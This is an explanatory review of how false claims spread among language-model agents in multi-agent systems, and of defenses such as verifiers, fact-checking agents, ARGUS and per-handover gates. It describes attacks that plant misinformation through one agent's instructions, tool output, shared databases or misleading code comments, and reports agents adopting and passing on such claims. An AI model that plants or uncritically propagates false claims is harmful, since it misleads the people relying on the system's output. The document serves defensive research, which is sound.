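# Verification and provenance defenses against false claims passed between language-model agents

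## How does a false claim spread from one language-model agent to others?

A language-model agent is a language model with a role, a context (the text it reads before it writes) and sometimes tools such as a search engine or a calculator. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as running in a loop of observation, reasoning and action. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to produce one result, such as a program or a report. Developers split work this way so that each agent can specialise, and in the hope that agents will catch one another's mistakes. But mistakes also spread between agents through the same messages.

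A system's topology is the pattern of which agents read which other agents' messages. *MESA* (2026), a study of which message channels matter most for security, lists common topologies, including the chain, where each agent reads the one before it; the hub or star, where everything passes through one central agent; and the mesh, where agents read each other freely. In software frameworks for assembling agents, such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, the developer declares the topology before the system runs.

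In an invented example, a city asks a team of four agents whether a bus line pays for itself. The research agent opens the operator's records, which show 1,200 riders a day, but writes 12,000. The analyst agent multiplies that by a two-euro fare, gets 24,000 euros a day against running costs of 9,000, and reports a large surplus. The writing agent recommends extending the line. The reviewing agent confirms that the ridership figure implies the surplus and that the surplus supports the recommendation, then approves. The line actually takes in 2,400 euros a day and loses money, but the other three agents missed the error because they never opened the records.

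The research agent here is a faulty agent, meaning one that sends false claims, whether by mistake or by design. If an attacker had set it up to inflate the figure, it would also be a malicious agent, but the other agents would receive the same message. "12,000 people ride the line each day" is an atomic claim, the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own. To check it, the system needs retrieval, which fetches documents from a search engine or database for a model to read. It then needs to test for entailment, meaning that one text, if true, makes another true. A small trained model usually scores this. The operator's records entail "fewer than 2,000 people ride the line each day" and contradict the figure of 12,000.

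The writing agent's advice depends on the wrong figure, 12,000, but the agent may never repeat it, in which case a search for the figure would miss the error. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output entails the falsehood or if its conclusion would fail without the falsehood in the agent's context.

### A model borrowed from epidemics

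Xie and colleagues follow one false atomic claim through a group of agents, round by round. They write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t, and call the average over all agents the coverage. Two numbers drive the process. The adoption probability β is the chance that a message carrying the claim leads one reader to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it during a round, through self-correction, an outside check or plain forgetting. The update rule is

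sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The term before the plus sign is the chance that the agent held the claim already and kept it. The rest is the chance that it did not hold the claim and now picks it up. Each upstream agent makes one independent attempt per round and a single success is enough, so the product gives the probability that all attempts fail. With β at 0.37, one colleague who certainly holds the claim passes it on with probability 0.37, and two such colleagues with probability 0.60.

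While hardly any agent holds the claim, the rule simplifies. The expected number of holders then multiplies each round by roughly 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the link matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. The error grows at first if

βρ > δ.

Epidemiologists have long used this condition. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) studied undirected networks, where every link runs both ways. They showed for a wide family of disease models that a network's shape affects the epidemic threshold only through the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix.

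The spectral radius measures how fast the number of possible message paths through a network grows as the paths get longer, counting paths that revisit the same agent. *Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) explains that in a connected network with two-way links, each added step multiplies the number of paths, over the long run, by the spectral radius. If every agent exchanges messages with k others, the spectral radius is k. For a star with m outer agents, it is √m. A network of one-way links with no loops has a spectral radius of zero because every path eventually ends, and adding a single loop raises it to at least one. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) restates this standard result.

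In a mesh of five agents that all read one another, each agent reads four others, so ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from runs of real models in groups of five, and for this mesh they obtained a β of 0.37. This makes βρ 1.48. No recovery rate can prevent early growth, because δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, it would already have passed it to about one and a half others. With the fitted δ of 0.025 and one agent holding the claim at the start, the update rule gives a coverage of 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. If β were 0.1, a value assumed here for comparison, βρ would be 0.4, and coverage would shrink from the start for any δ above 0.4.

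The fitted values for all four topologies are below. The spectral radii follow from the link patterns that Xie and colleagues specify.

| Topology, five agents | Spectral radius ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, links both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some random return links | 0 to 1.73, depending on the draw | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.47 | 0.82 |
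| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

### Where a defense can act

The condition has three quantities in it, and a defense can work on any of them.

Some defenses make agents adopt claims less readily, which lowers β. A verifier, meaning an agent or program that judges whether a claim is true or supported, can stop a message before its recipients read it. A trust score, a number based on an agent's past performance, can reduce the weight that readers give to its messages. Other defenses correct errors that agents already hold, which raises δ. Provenance, a record of which agent made a claim, on what evidence, and which agents passed it on, makes this easier by showing which later messages need correction. Still other defenses remove links between agents, which lowers ρ. Researchers call this pruning when it cuts off a suspected agent.

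The fitted mesh illustrates how much each of these would have to change on its own. With δ at 0.025, β would have to fall below about 0.006, or one adoption in 160 exposures. Raising δ alone cannot satisfy the condition, as shown above. Pruning one agent leaves a mesh of four with a spectral radius of 3, and βρ is still 1.11. Pruning stops the spread if it isolates the only agent holding the claim, but it comes too late once a second agent has adopted it. To satisfy the condition by removing links alone, a developer would have to break every loop, since one remaining loop keeps ρ at 1 or above. Combinations look more promising. With β at 0.1 and one agent removed, a recovery rate above 0.3 is enough.

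Removing links also has a drawback, because agents use them to compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated the trade-off for agents that each judge correctly 65% of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. If the judgements are independent, an agent needs sixteen neighbours for the vote to be right 90% of the time. Language models share training data and make correlated mistakes, so extra neighbours probably help less in practice.

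### Where the model falls short

The growth condition, βρ > δ, fails most plainly for a one-way chain. Xie and colleagues build theirs from four links, each running from one agent to the next with none running back, so its spectral radius is exactly zero and βρ can never exceed δ. Read literally, the condition rules out growth, yet coverage reached 0.92. This does not contradict the mathematics, because the spectral radius describes what happens over many rounds of reuse, and in a chain every route ends at the last agent. A claim can travel the full length of the chain before that long-run behaviour matters, and the bus-line figure needed only three handovers to reach the reviewer. The chance that a claim survives each handover is a more useful measure for a chain. The fitted β of 0.92 is only a rough guide to that chance, because the fit starts all five agents at the average coverage seen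 after the first round instead of placing the claim with the first agent.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a model better suited to such workflows in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They treat each call to an agent as a separate point, so even a discussion with several rounds of feedback becomes a one-way graph. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then add up the effects along paths of every length from the source to the final answer. This gives an estimate, without using a threshold, of how much of the error reaches the final answer. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, their predictions of which set-ups would be most affected had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects.

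Their experiments also show a milder effect from a single faulty input. On questions that require combining several documents, an error given to one agent lowered final accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the input shared by all agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions, and in five of six frameworks every agent ended up adopting it. This near-total spread should not be generalized to every error by one agent, because the second study measured adoption of the planted claim rather than correct answers, and a notice in standing instructions meets little competing evidence.

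How far a false claim spreads also depends on where it starts, so a single infection rate cannot describe the whole network. In LangGraph, a star-shaped system, Xie and colleagues found that a claim planted at the hub reached all agents, while one planted at an outer agent had an infection rate of 9.7%.

The β values in the table measure how readily agents copy a meaningless codeword. Xie and colleagues planted the codeword and counted an agent as infected once it copied it exactly. This isolates the effect of the topology, but copying a codeword is very different from accepting a false figure. Each fit also adjusts two parameters to only four points on an averaged curve, so a close match is weak evidence for the model. Their fits to logs of actual attacks are more informative. The mesh-shaped AutoGen had a β of 0.363, close to the codeword value, but the two star-shaped systems differed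 widely. CrewAI had a β of 0.22, and planted claims succeeded in 42% of its runs, while LangGraph had a β of 0.47, and they succeeded in nearly 100%. So β depends on the software and its prompts as well as on the topology. Crossing the threshold also does not determine the outcome of a short run. With the strictest setting of a message filter from the same paper, final coverage in AutoGen fell from 0.76 to 0.08 even though βρ stayed above δ. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

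Other work casts doubt on whether β is fixed. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post, and varied how many of its contacts had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model's probability of sharing it was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. This suggests that a β measured in one group may not hold in a larger one or for a different claim, although sharing a post is not the same as relying on a claim.

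Extra links do not always speed up the spread either. In a test by Niu and colleagues with six copies of the model grok-4.3, the average number of agents that adopted a false claim directly from its source rose from 0.67 to 1.67 as each agent's neighbours increased from two to five. A third of the exposed agents adopted it in every case, so the increase came entirely from the larger audience. Niu and colleagues also prove that adding links does not change the threshold if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), Qwen models took an average of 5.07 rounds to accept fabricated claims in fully connected groups and 3.73 in groups split into two communities, the opposite of what the spectral radius would suggest. Agents with more neighbours may take longer to accept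 a claim because they receive more conflicting messages.

The assumption of independent attempts may be the weakest part of the model. It implies that the first colleague to repeat a claim has the largest effect and each further one adds less. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small Qwen and Mistral models how many of ten peers had accepted a weather forecast, and measured how adoption changed with that number. The curve was S-shaped, with a few endorsements having little effect before adoption rose steeply. In one condition, a model became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast once three expert peers, or about nine unreliable ones, had accepted it. If larger models behave similarly, a lone false claim will die out more often than the threshold condition predicts, and several agents with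 the same error will be more dangerous than their number suggests. This would fit the gap that Yu and colleagues found between single and shared errors.

An agent's recovery also depended on its peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas kept adding agents that never gave up the claim. Once the whole group had adopted it, they removed these agents step by step, and the group stayed at full adoption even after the last one was gone. A constant recovery rate δ cannot reproduce this result. It matters for the choice of defense because a correction that clears a claim from one agent in the first round may have no effect a few rounds later, when all the agents around it repeat the claim.

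## Does a fact-checking agent with outside sources catch false claims?

A fact-checking agent is a verifier that reads messages on their way between agents, looks up the claims in them, and corrects or stops any that the evidence contradicts. In the bus-line example, it would have opened the operator's records. In published tests, verifiers with a search tool catch most false claims but also reject a fair number of true ones. Few of these tests involve messages between agents.

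### One claim, step by step

Suppose the research agent writes to the analyst that the line carries 12,000 riders a day at a fare of two euros, and that the city should be proud of it. The verifier first splits the message into two atomic claims, the ridership and the fare. It leaves out the remark about pride, which is an opinion that no document could settle. In *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent called the Clerk does this work, discarding instructions, suggestions and subjective statements. Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so if the message had read "it carries 12,000 a day", the verifier would have to replace "it" with the name of the line before searching.

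Next the verifier chooses which claims to check, since checking each one takes at least one search and one model call. It starts with the ridership figure here because the surplus depends on it. A ridership figure ten times too high reverses the recommendation, while a ten-cent error in the fare would not change it.

The verifier then writes a query. "Average daily ridership of the line, operator's annual report" is better than "12,000 riders a day", which may return any page that contains the number. The search returns a handful of documents, and the verifier judges whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. The operator's records show 1,200 riders, which refutes the claim. If the search had found only a total for the whole bus network, the right verdict would have been "not enough information", and the verifier could have tried a narrower query.

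Finally, the verifier passes, corrects or blocks the message. Correcting only the false part, called rectification, changes 12,000 to 1,200 and keeps the correct fare. The analyst then reports a loss instead of a surplus. Blocking would also stop the false figure, but it would withhold the fare too. Passing claims with an open verdict lets some falsehoods through, but blocking them prevents the agents from using anything that nobody has published.

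### Reviewers without a search tool

Early reviewing agents did not search outside sources. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two designs in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's prompt to question the results it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. The researchers created faulty agents either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it made inconspicuous mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages.

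These safeguards restored up to 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty agents, which the paper's abstract describes as recovering up to 96.4% of the errors those agents made. The figure comes from Self-collab, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, which solved 76.2% of 164 programming problems when every agent worked properly. Rewriting the coder's instructions cut this to 43.3%, a loss of 32.9 points. With the Challenger and the Inspector together, the system solved 75.0%, regaining 31.7 of the 32.9 points, or 96.4%. This is the best case, and it doesn't show how many errors the Inspector found. When the researchers inserted the errors directly, the same calculation gives 93%. When no agent was faulty, the system with the safeguards solved 76.8% of the problems, so they did no harm.

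Programming suits this kind of review because a model can often spot a wrong loop by reading the code. Self-collab also runs the code through a compiler, which is a kind of outside check. By contrast, rereading a claim about how many people take a bus would not show whether the number is right. Even with code, a comment stating that the bug had been corrected could lead agents in all six systems that Huang and colleagues studied to accept code that was still wrong.

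Self-review helped much less in later tests with planted falsehoods. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) told agents to re-examine their intended actions before taking them, an approach that resembles the Challenger. Averaged over three kinds of attack, this raised the share of tasks completed by only 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on the model.

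### ARGUS

Li and colleagues built a stronger defense, ARGUS, and a set of 108 tasks called MisinfoTask to test it. In one task, the agents must plan how to raise the share of renewable energy in a national grid from 15% to 50% in 15 years. Each task comes with a false claim, four to eight plausible arguments for it, and the facts that refute them. A planning agent divides the work among three to six agents, which exchange messages for five rounds before a final agent writes the answer. The attacker puts the false arguments into one agent's instructions, a tool's output, or a document database that all the agents share.

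ARGUS places a corrector on selected links between agents. Before the first round there are no messages to go by, so it selects links by their position in the network. The score of a link e is

score(e) = Σ σᵢⱼ(e) / σᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of agents, σᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths from agent i to agent j, and σᵢⱼ(e) is the number of those paths that use the link. ARGUS first takes the highest-scoring outgoing link of each agent, so that it covers as many senders as possible, and then fills any remaining places with the next best links.

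After each round, the corrector records the suspected goals of the misinformation. In the bus example, one might be "make the line look profitable". ARGUS compares every sentence of every message with these goals using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A link whose messages contain a close match gets a high relevance score. When ARGUS chooses links for the next round, it gives relevance a weight of 0.6, and position and volume of traffic 0.2 each. A message praising the line's finances would therefore make its link more likely to be chosen, even if the message never mentioned ridership.

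The corrector goes through an intercepted message sentence by sentence, picks out doubtful statements and checks them against the underlying model's existing knowledge, without consulting outside sources. If it finds a conflict, it rewrites the statement to fit the rest of the message, keeps whatever was correct and explains the mistake.

A GPT-4o judge scored the results for "toxicity" and success rate. Toxicity measures how closely the final answer matches the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 10. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the answer comes close enough to a reference solution. Without an attack, toxicity averaged 1.28 and the success rate was 87.5%. The table gives averages over the three kinds of attack.

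| Model | Toxicity, no defense | Toxicity, ARGUS | Success, no defense | Success, ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.22 | 3.43 | 67.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 3.51 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.59 | 3.25 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 4.12 | 3.40 | 68.0% | 72.4% |

The average gain in success is about 7 percentage points. (The 10.33% in the paper's abstract appears to be the relative gain.) ARGUS recovered a little over two fifths of the lost performance, compared with 96.4% for the Inspector, although the tasks and attacks were very different. It cut toxicity most against false tool output (36%) and least against the poisoned database (20%). The smaller cut for the database is plausible because every agent can read a shared database directly, while a corrector on the links has access only to what the agents then write to each other.

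Under all three attacks, toxicity rose steadily over the five rounds in the undefended system and fell from round to round with ARGUS. Repeated correction seems essential. When Li and colleagues switched it off, toxicity under the attack on one agent's instructions was 4.63, compared with 3.50 for the full system and 4.88 with no defense. This fits Banerjee and Moghaddas's finding that agents hold on to a claim while their peers keep repeating it.

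Most of the benefit also disappeared when ARGUS could not re-select which links to monitor between rounds, with toxicity at 4.55. It is hard to see why, since ARGUS monitored all but one link in these experiments and a single unwatched link should not matter so much. This high coverage also means that the tests barely show whether ARGUS can find the important links when it can monitor only a few.

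The researchers also gave the corrector the true facts for each task, and toxicity fell only slightly further, from 3.50 to 3.32. The corrector therefore mostly had the knowledge it needed for these tasks, and the remaining damage had another cause, perhaps agents that read the correction but did not accept it. This result probably does not extend to claims such as the ridership figure, because MisinfoTask contains only falsehoods that contradict what a well-trained model should already have learned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recent or changing information will need other defenses.

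### Adding outside evidence to message checks

In *When Evidence Shapes Collaboration*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) present K-GAT, a system that retrieves evidence from a database of linked facts built from Wikipedia and uses it to decide which agents to create and how to connect them. While the agents work, a verifier compares their messages with the evidence. If it finds an unsupported or inconsistent statement, it revises the message or ends the run.

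On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, this verifier raised accuracy from 50.00% to 50.75%. Giving the retrieved evidence to a single Qwen-3-8B model helped far more, raising its accuracy from 33.1% to 39.2%. The experiment was a weak test of checking messages because the researchers planted no false claims, so there may have been little to catch, and the agents had already read the same evidence as the verifier. A fairer test would make one of the agents faulty and give the verifier documents that the agents had not seen.

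### What claim-checking systems can add

Much of the evidence on search comes from systems that check claims submitted by users. Several agents look for evidence and debate it, and the system returns a verdict. All the agents are checkers, and no separate verifier checks what they write to each other. The results still show how often searching and judging lead to the right verdict on a claim that someone has already isolated.

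These tests are less informative about the rest of the procedure. A test set supplies the claims, so the system never has to choose which sentence of a long message to check, and no other agent has to accept the correction. The claims also concern public facts, whereas agents often write to each other about private files, a program's output or a sum they have just worked out, where a web search would find nothing. A verifier that checks messages between agents will therefore probably do worse than the figures below.

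In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) set up a debate between two agents with different search tools. One retrieves passages from an index of Wikipedia and the other searches the live web, and each reads the three best matches. In the first round, they write their queries from the claim alone. From the second round on, each sees the other's last answer and may change its query before searching again. In one example, a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the early queries found only his statistics for single seasons, and the agents could not reach a verdict. They were able to reach one after a new query for his career total of runs batted in returned 1,860.

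The debate ends early only if the two agents agree and their answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and above 0.8 for relevance. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, and relevance measures how directly the answer addresses the claim. If three rounds pass without an agreement that meets both thresholds, a third agent decides based on the whole debate and these scores.

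With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD gave the right verdict on 71.0% of claims, averaged over four test sets. The same model alone scored 47.0%, a debate without search 52.9%, and a debate with a single search at the start 68.0%. Jeong and colleagues used only 200 claims from each set, so each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the 3-point lead over a single search could be chance. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, that lead was 17.5 points.

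Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the two agents different tools. When both agents had the same tool, accuracy was 5.5 to 11 points lower, depending on the test set. Rewriting the queries in each round added at most 2.5 points, and nothing on one set.

Ning and colleagues asked whether agents should search when they are already confident. In their system, three agents with roles such as critic or scientist judge each atomic claim over two rounds, and the majority decides. The first of three search rules lets each agent choose whether to search before its first statement. The second makes that search compulsory. The third keeps the initial search optional and ends the debate if the first round is unanimous, but requires a search before the second round if the agents disagree.

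The table shows each rule's F1 score for detecting false claims with GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were justified, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test set | Optional search | Compulsory search | Compulsory after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| FacToolQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| BingCheck | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
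| FELM-WK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| FactEval-CN (Chinese) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Each column averages 0.68, so these results give no general reason to require a search. Ning and colleagues consider the third rule the weakest because agents sometimes agree on a wrong verdict in the first round, which ends the debate before they can correct it. Having a search tool available matters much more than the rule for using it. Without the tool, the share of false claims that GPT-4o-mini caught fell from 76% to 52% on BingCheck and from 75% to 48% on FacToolQA.

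### Where the verifier itself goes wrong

Even with the tool, GPT-4o-mini made many mistakes. Across the five test sets, it caught 59% to 84% of the false claims and rejected 14% to 23% of the true ones. As a result, 30% to 45% of the claims it rejected were true. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models should do better, but the share of their rejected claims that are true can be calculated the same way.

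In an actual team of agents, a much higher proportion of rejections could be mistaken, because false claims will usually be rarer than in a test set. A quarter of the claims in Factcheck-Bench are false. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 claims in a team's messages are false, and that the verifier is as accurate as GPT-4o-mini was on Factcheck-Bench. It would catch 42 of the false claims but also reject about 220 of the 950 true ones, so five out of six rejections would be mistaken. A verifier that rewrites or blocks every claim it rejects could then do more damage than the occasional faulty agent.

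Some of these errors come from reading claims too literally. In one case, the claim put the area of the Arctic Ocean at "about 14.05 million square kilometers", and the sources gave 14.06 to 14.09 million. One agent rejected the claim because the number fell outside that range. The other two agents outvoted it, but if it had been the only verifier, its error would have stood.

Fact-checking systems also differ in how they handle missing evidence. Tool-MAD allows "not enough information" as a verdict, whereas MAD-Fact must label every claim true or false, so a true claim that nobody has documented may count as false. Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, removed claims without verifiable evidence from their test sets, so their results don't show what a verifier should do with a claim it can't check, such as one based on a private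 spreadsheet.

The system shows one way to decide when to keep searching. An agent starts with Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and checks after each step whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can follow more links in the database or search the web for the missing information. On claims drawn from Wikipedia, Wikidata alone gave an accuracy of 72.3%, averaged over true and false claims, and the full system reached 91.9%. On claims collected from the web, the full system scored 73.2%, barely better than web search alone at 72.4%. Combining the two sources without letting the agent decide what to search for next scored 69.4%, below web search alone, so adding evidence can reduce accuracy.

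When sources conflict, a verifier needs a rule for choosing between them. Gong and colleagues rank them in advance, treating Wikidata as more precise and the web as a source of possibilities to consider. This guards against unreliable pages, but it could favour an outdated database entry over current news. Tool-MAD gives weight to the answer that is more faithful to its own documents, which doesn't help if those documents are wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ADMIT* that planted documents can mislead a fact-checking agent even when its search results include credible evidence.

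Sometimes the search results and the test set conflict only because they date from different times. Tool-MAD's web search refuted a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers by showing that the chief had recently died, but the test set still listed the claim as true. Adding a date to each atomic claim would prevent many of these conflicts.

A verifier may also make the same mistakes as the agents it checks, especially in the Inspector and ARGUS, which rely on what a model learned in training. If the agents and the corrector learned the same error, the corrector will find no conflict. One obvious remedy, using a different model as the verifier, did not help in the one direct test here. Ning and colleagues replaced three copies of GPT-4o-mini with one copy each of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude-3-Haiku. The mixed group caught fewer false claims on all four test sets, by 2 to 7 percentage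 points, because its members misled one another more often and found it harder to agree.

That test mixed models within a debate, so an independent verifier from another model family could still help. But together with the gains Jeong and colleagues got from mixing search tools, the result suggests that a verifier's sources may matter more than its model. In the bus example, a second model that read only the research agent's message would probably approve it, while a copy of the same model with access to the operator's records could find the error.

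## At which point in a chain of agents should claims be checked?

Suppose the bus-line team can run only one check against the operator's records. A verifier placed right after the research agent would have a single number to compare, 12,000 against 1,200. A verifier placed after the reviewing agent would receive a recommendation to extend the line and would have to trace that back to the ridership figure. But the earlier check cannot catch mistakes that the analyst or the writing agent makes later.

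Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue for checking claims early. In their example, a research agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent turns this into "an 8.3% YoY increase". A writer agent attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and a reviewer agent, which has no source documents, approves the text as well reasoned. After the first step, a verifier only has to compare one number with one line of a company filing. After the third, it also has to recognise that the growth rate depends on that number and that the increase may not have happened.

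### How detection falls along the chain

Singh and Pawar built a chain with these four roles and gave it 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. Immediately after the first agent's turn, a script altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Each later agent read only the message before it.

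Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, so it could only judge whether a figure looked plausible. The other, a simple program, compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's unaltered text.

| Detector | Researcher | Analyst | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 72.0% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 50.9% |
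| Numeric matcher | 91.9% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Either | 97.7% | 84.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Most of the loss came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewrite almost irreversibly destroys the information a verifier needs. But the matcher still found two thirds of the altered figures in the finished report, which fits poorly with that conclusion.

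The percentages also don't show whether an undetected altered figure had become hard to recognise or the writer had left it out. In a separate run of the chain with a different model and no checks, only 65.9% of the altered figures were still in the writer's text. The matcher detected 65.0% at that stage, so it may have found nearly every false number that was still there.

A stronger judge catches more false figures but still misses some. Singh and Pawar had four other models look for the altered figures in the researcher's output, again without the filings. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four caught more of the altered percentages than of the altered dollar amounts, probably because a cost figure that is 20% too high can look ordinary.

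### Checking at every handover

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three arrangements: no check, a check after the last agent, and a check at each of the three handovers. The handover checks, or gates, used a numeric matcher and marked false values, with an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| Result | No check | End check | Gate at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
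| Altered figures surviving | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar infer that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could only report errors, not edit the text, and there was no later agent to act on a warning. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore probably due to chance, and the large one between 58.4% and 16.2% reflects whether errors were corrected at least as much as when the check took place.

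A fairer comparison would use an end check that could rewrite the report or send it back. The matcher found many altered figures at the last stage, so such a check might remove many of them. But it would also have to recalculate every growth rate and rewrite every explanation that depended on those figures. That extra work is a good reason to check early, even if errors can still be detected late.

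The gates also relied on a matcher that compared each message with reference answers, which a working system would not have. A real verifier has to find the right document first and can misread it, so the gates' catch rates are best read as an upper limit.

The first gate caught 75.4% of the altered figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar take this decline as evidence that errors become unrecoverable, and recommend prioritizing the first gate over the others. However, each rate is a share of all 346 figures, including those that earlier gates helped to remove. Dividing each rate by the share of altered figures still in the text at that gate gives a rough estimate of how well the gate caught those that remained.

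| Handover | Caught, share of all 346 | Still in the text | Caught, share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

On this measure, the second gate did almost as well as the first. The third was clearly weaker but still caught a good part of what remained.

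The second gate may also have contributed more than its few new catches. The second and third gates caught only five altered figures that the first had missed, bringing the total caught to 76.9%. But 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's output after the first gate had flagged three quarters of them, and that share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate had flagged many of them again. Repeated correction was also what made ARGUS effective. None of the three arrangements used the first gate alone, so the advice to fund it first has not been tested directly.

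Reports checked by the gates scored 3.93 for quality, compared with 4.44 for those checked at the end. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference mainly to 87 of the 266 caught figures, where the gate suppressed the false value but the next agent failed to carry over the correction, leaving a gap in the report. They suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. The gates may have reduced quality by less than this difference, because the end check changed no text and so can't explain why its reports scored higher than unchecked ones. Compared with the unchecked reports, the loss is 0.23 points. The grader also scored only internal consistency, without access to the filings, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

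### Predicting how many errors survive

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next step depends only on the present state. Here the state is the form of the error: a raw figure, a derived number, a piece of narrative or an approved conclusion. They take the share of figures that each gate missed and multiply:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of the altered figures survive, but 16.2% survived in the experiment. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

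A more basic problem is that the multiplication is valid only if each factor describes the errors that got past the previous gates, and these factors describe all 346. Gates caught 266 figures at least once, so 80, or 23.1%, passed every gate, which is more than twice the product. Actual survival was below 23.1% because agents also drop figures that no gate has flagged. If the 80 had disappeared at the same rate as in the unchecked chain, 0.231 × 0.607, or 14.0%, would have survived. The two-point gap between this estimate and measured survival could be figures that a gate flagged and a later agent kept anyway. The formula also fails for a chain without gates, where every factor is 1. It predicts that every error survives, but only 60.7% did.

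It leaves out new errors as well. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, include them in a purely theoretical model:

mₜ₊₁ = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) mₜ

Here mₜ is the probability that the work is wrong after step t, g is the chance that an agent makes a new error, and ρ is the chance that a check catches an inherited error. Even a perfect check leaves an error rate of g, because the next agent can still make a new error.

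The better place for a single gate depends on the disputed catch rate of a late gate. In the model, each of four agents makes a new error 10% of the time, so without checks the final output is wrong 34% of the time. A gate at the first handover that catches 75.4% of errors lowers this to 29%. A gate at the last handover does equally well if it catches 23% of inherited errors. The first handover is therefore better at Singh and Pawar's figure of 10.7%, but the last is better at the adjusted figure of 43%, where the output is wrong 24% of the time. This calculation ignores the extra work of repairing an error late.

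### Where errors enter

Singh and Pawar planted every error immediately after the first agent, which favours an early gate. In ordinary use, errors can start anywhere, and studies disagree about where they start.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault that caused each failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This favours early checks, but a single check at the first handover would come too soon to use evidence that appears after the mistake.

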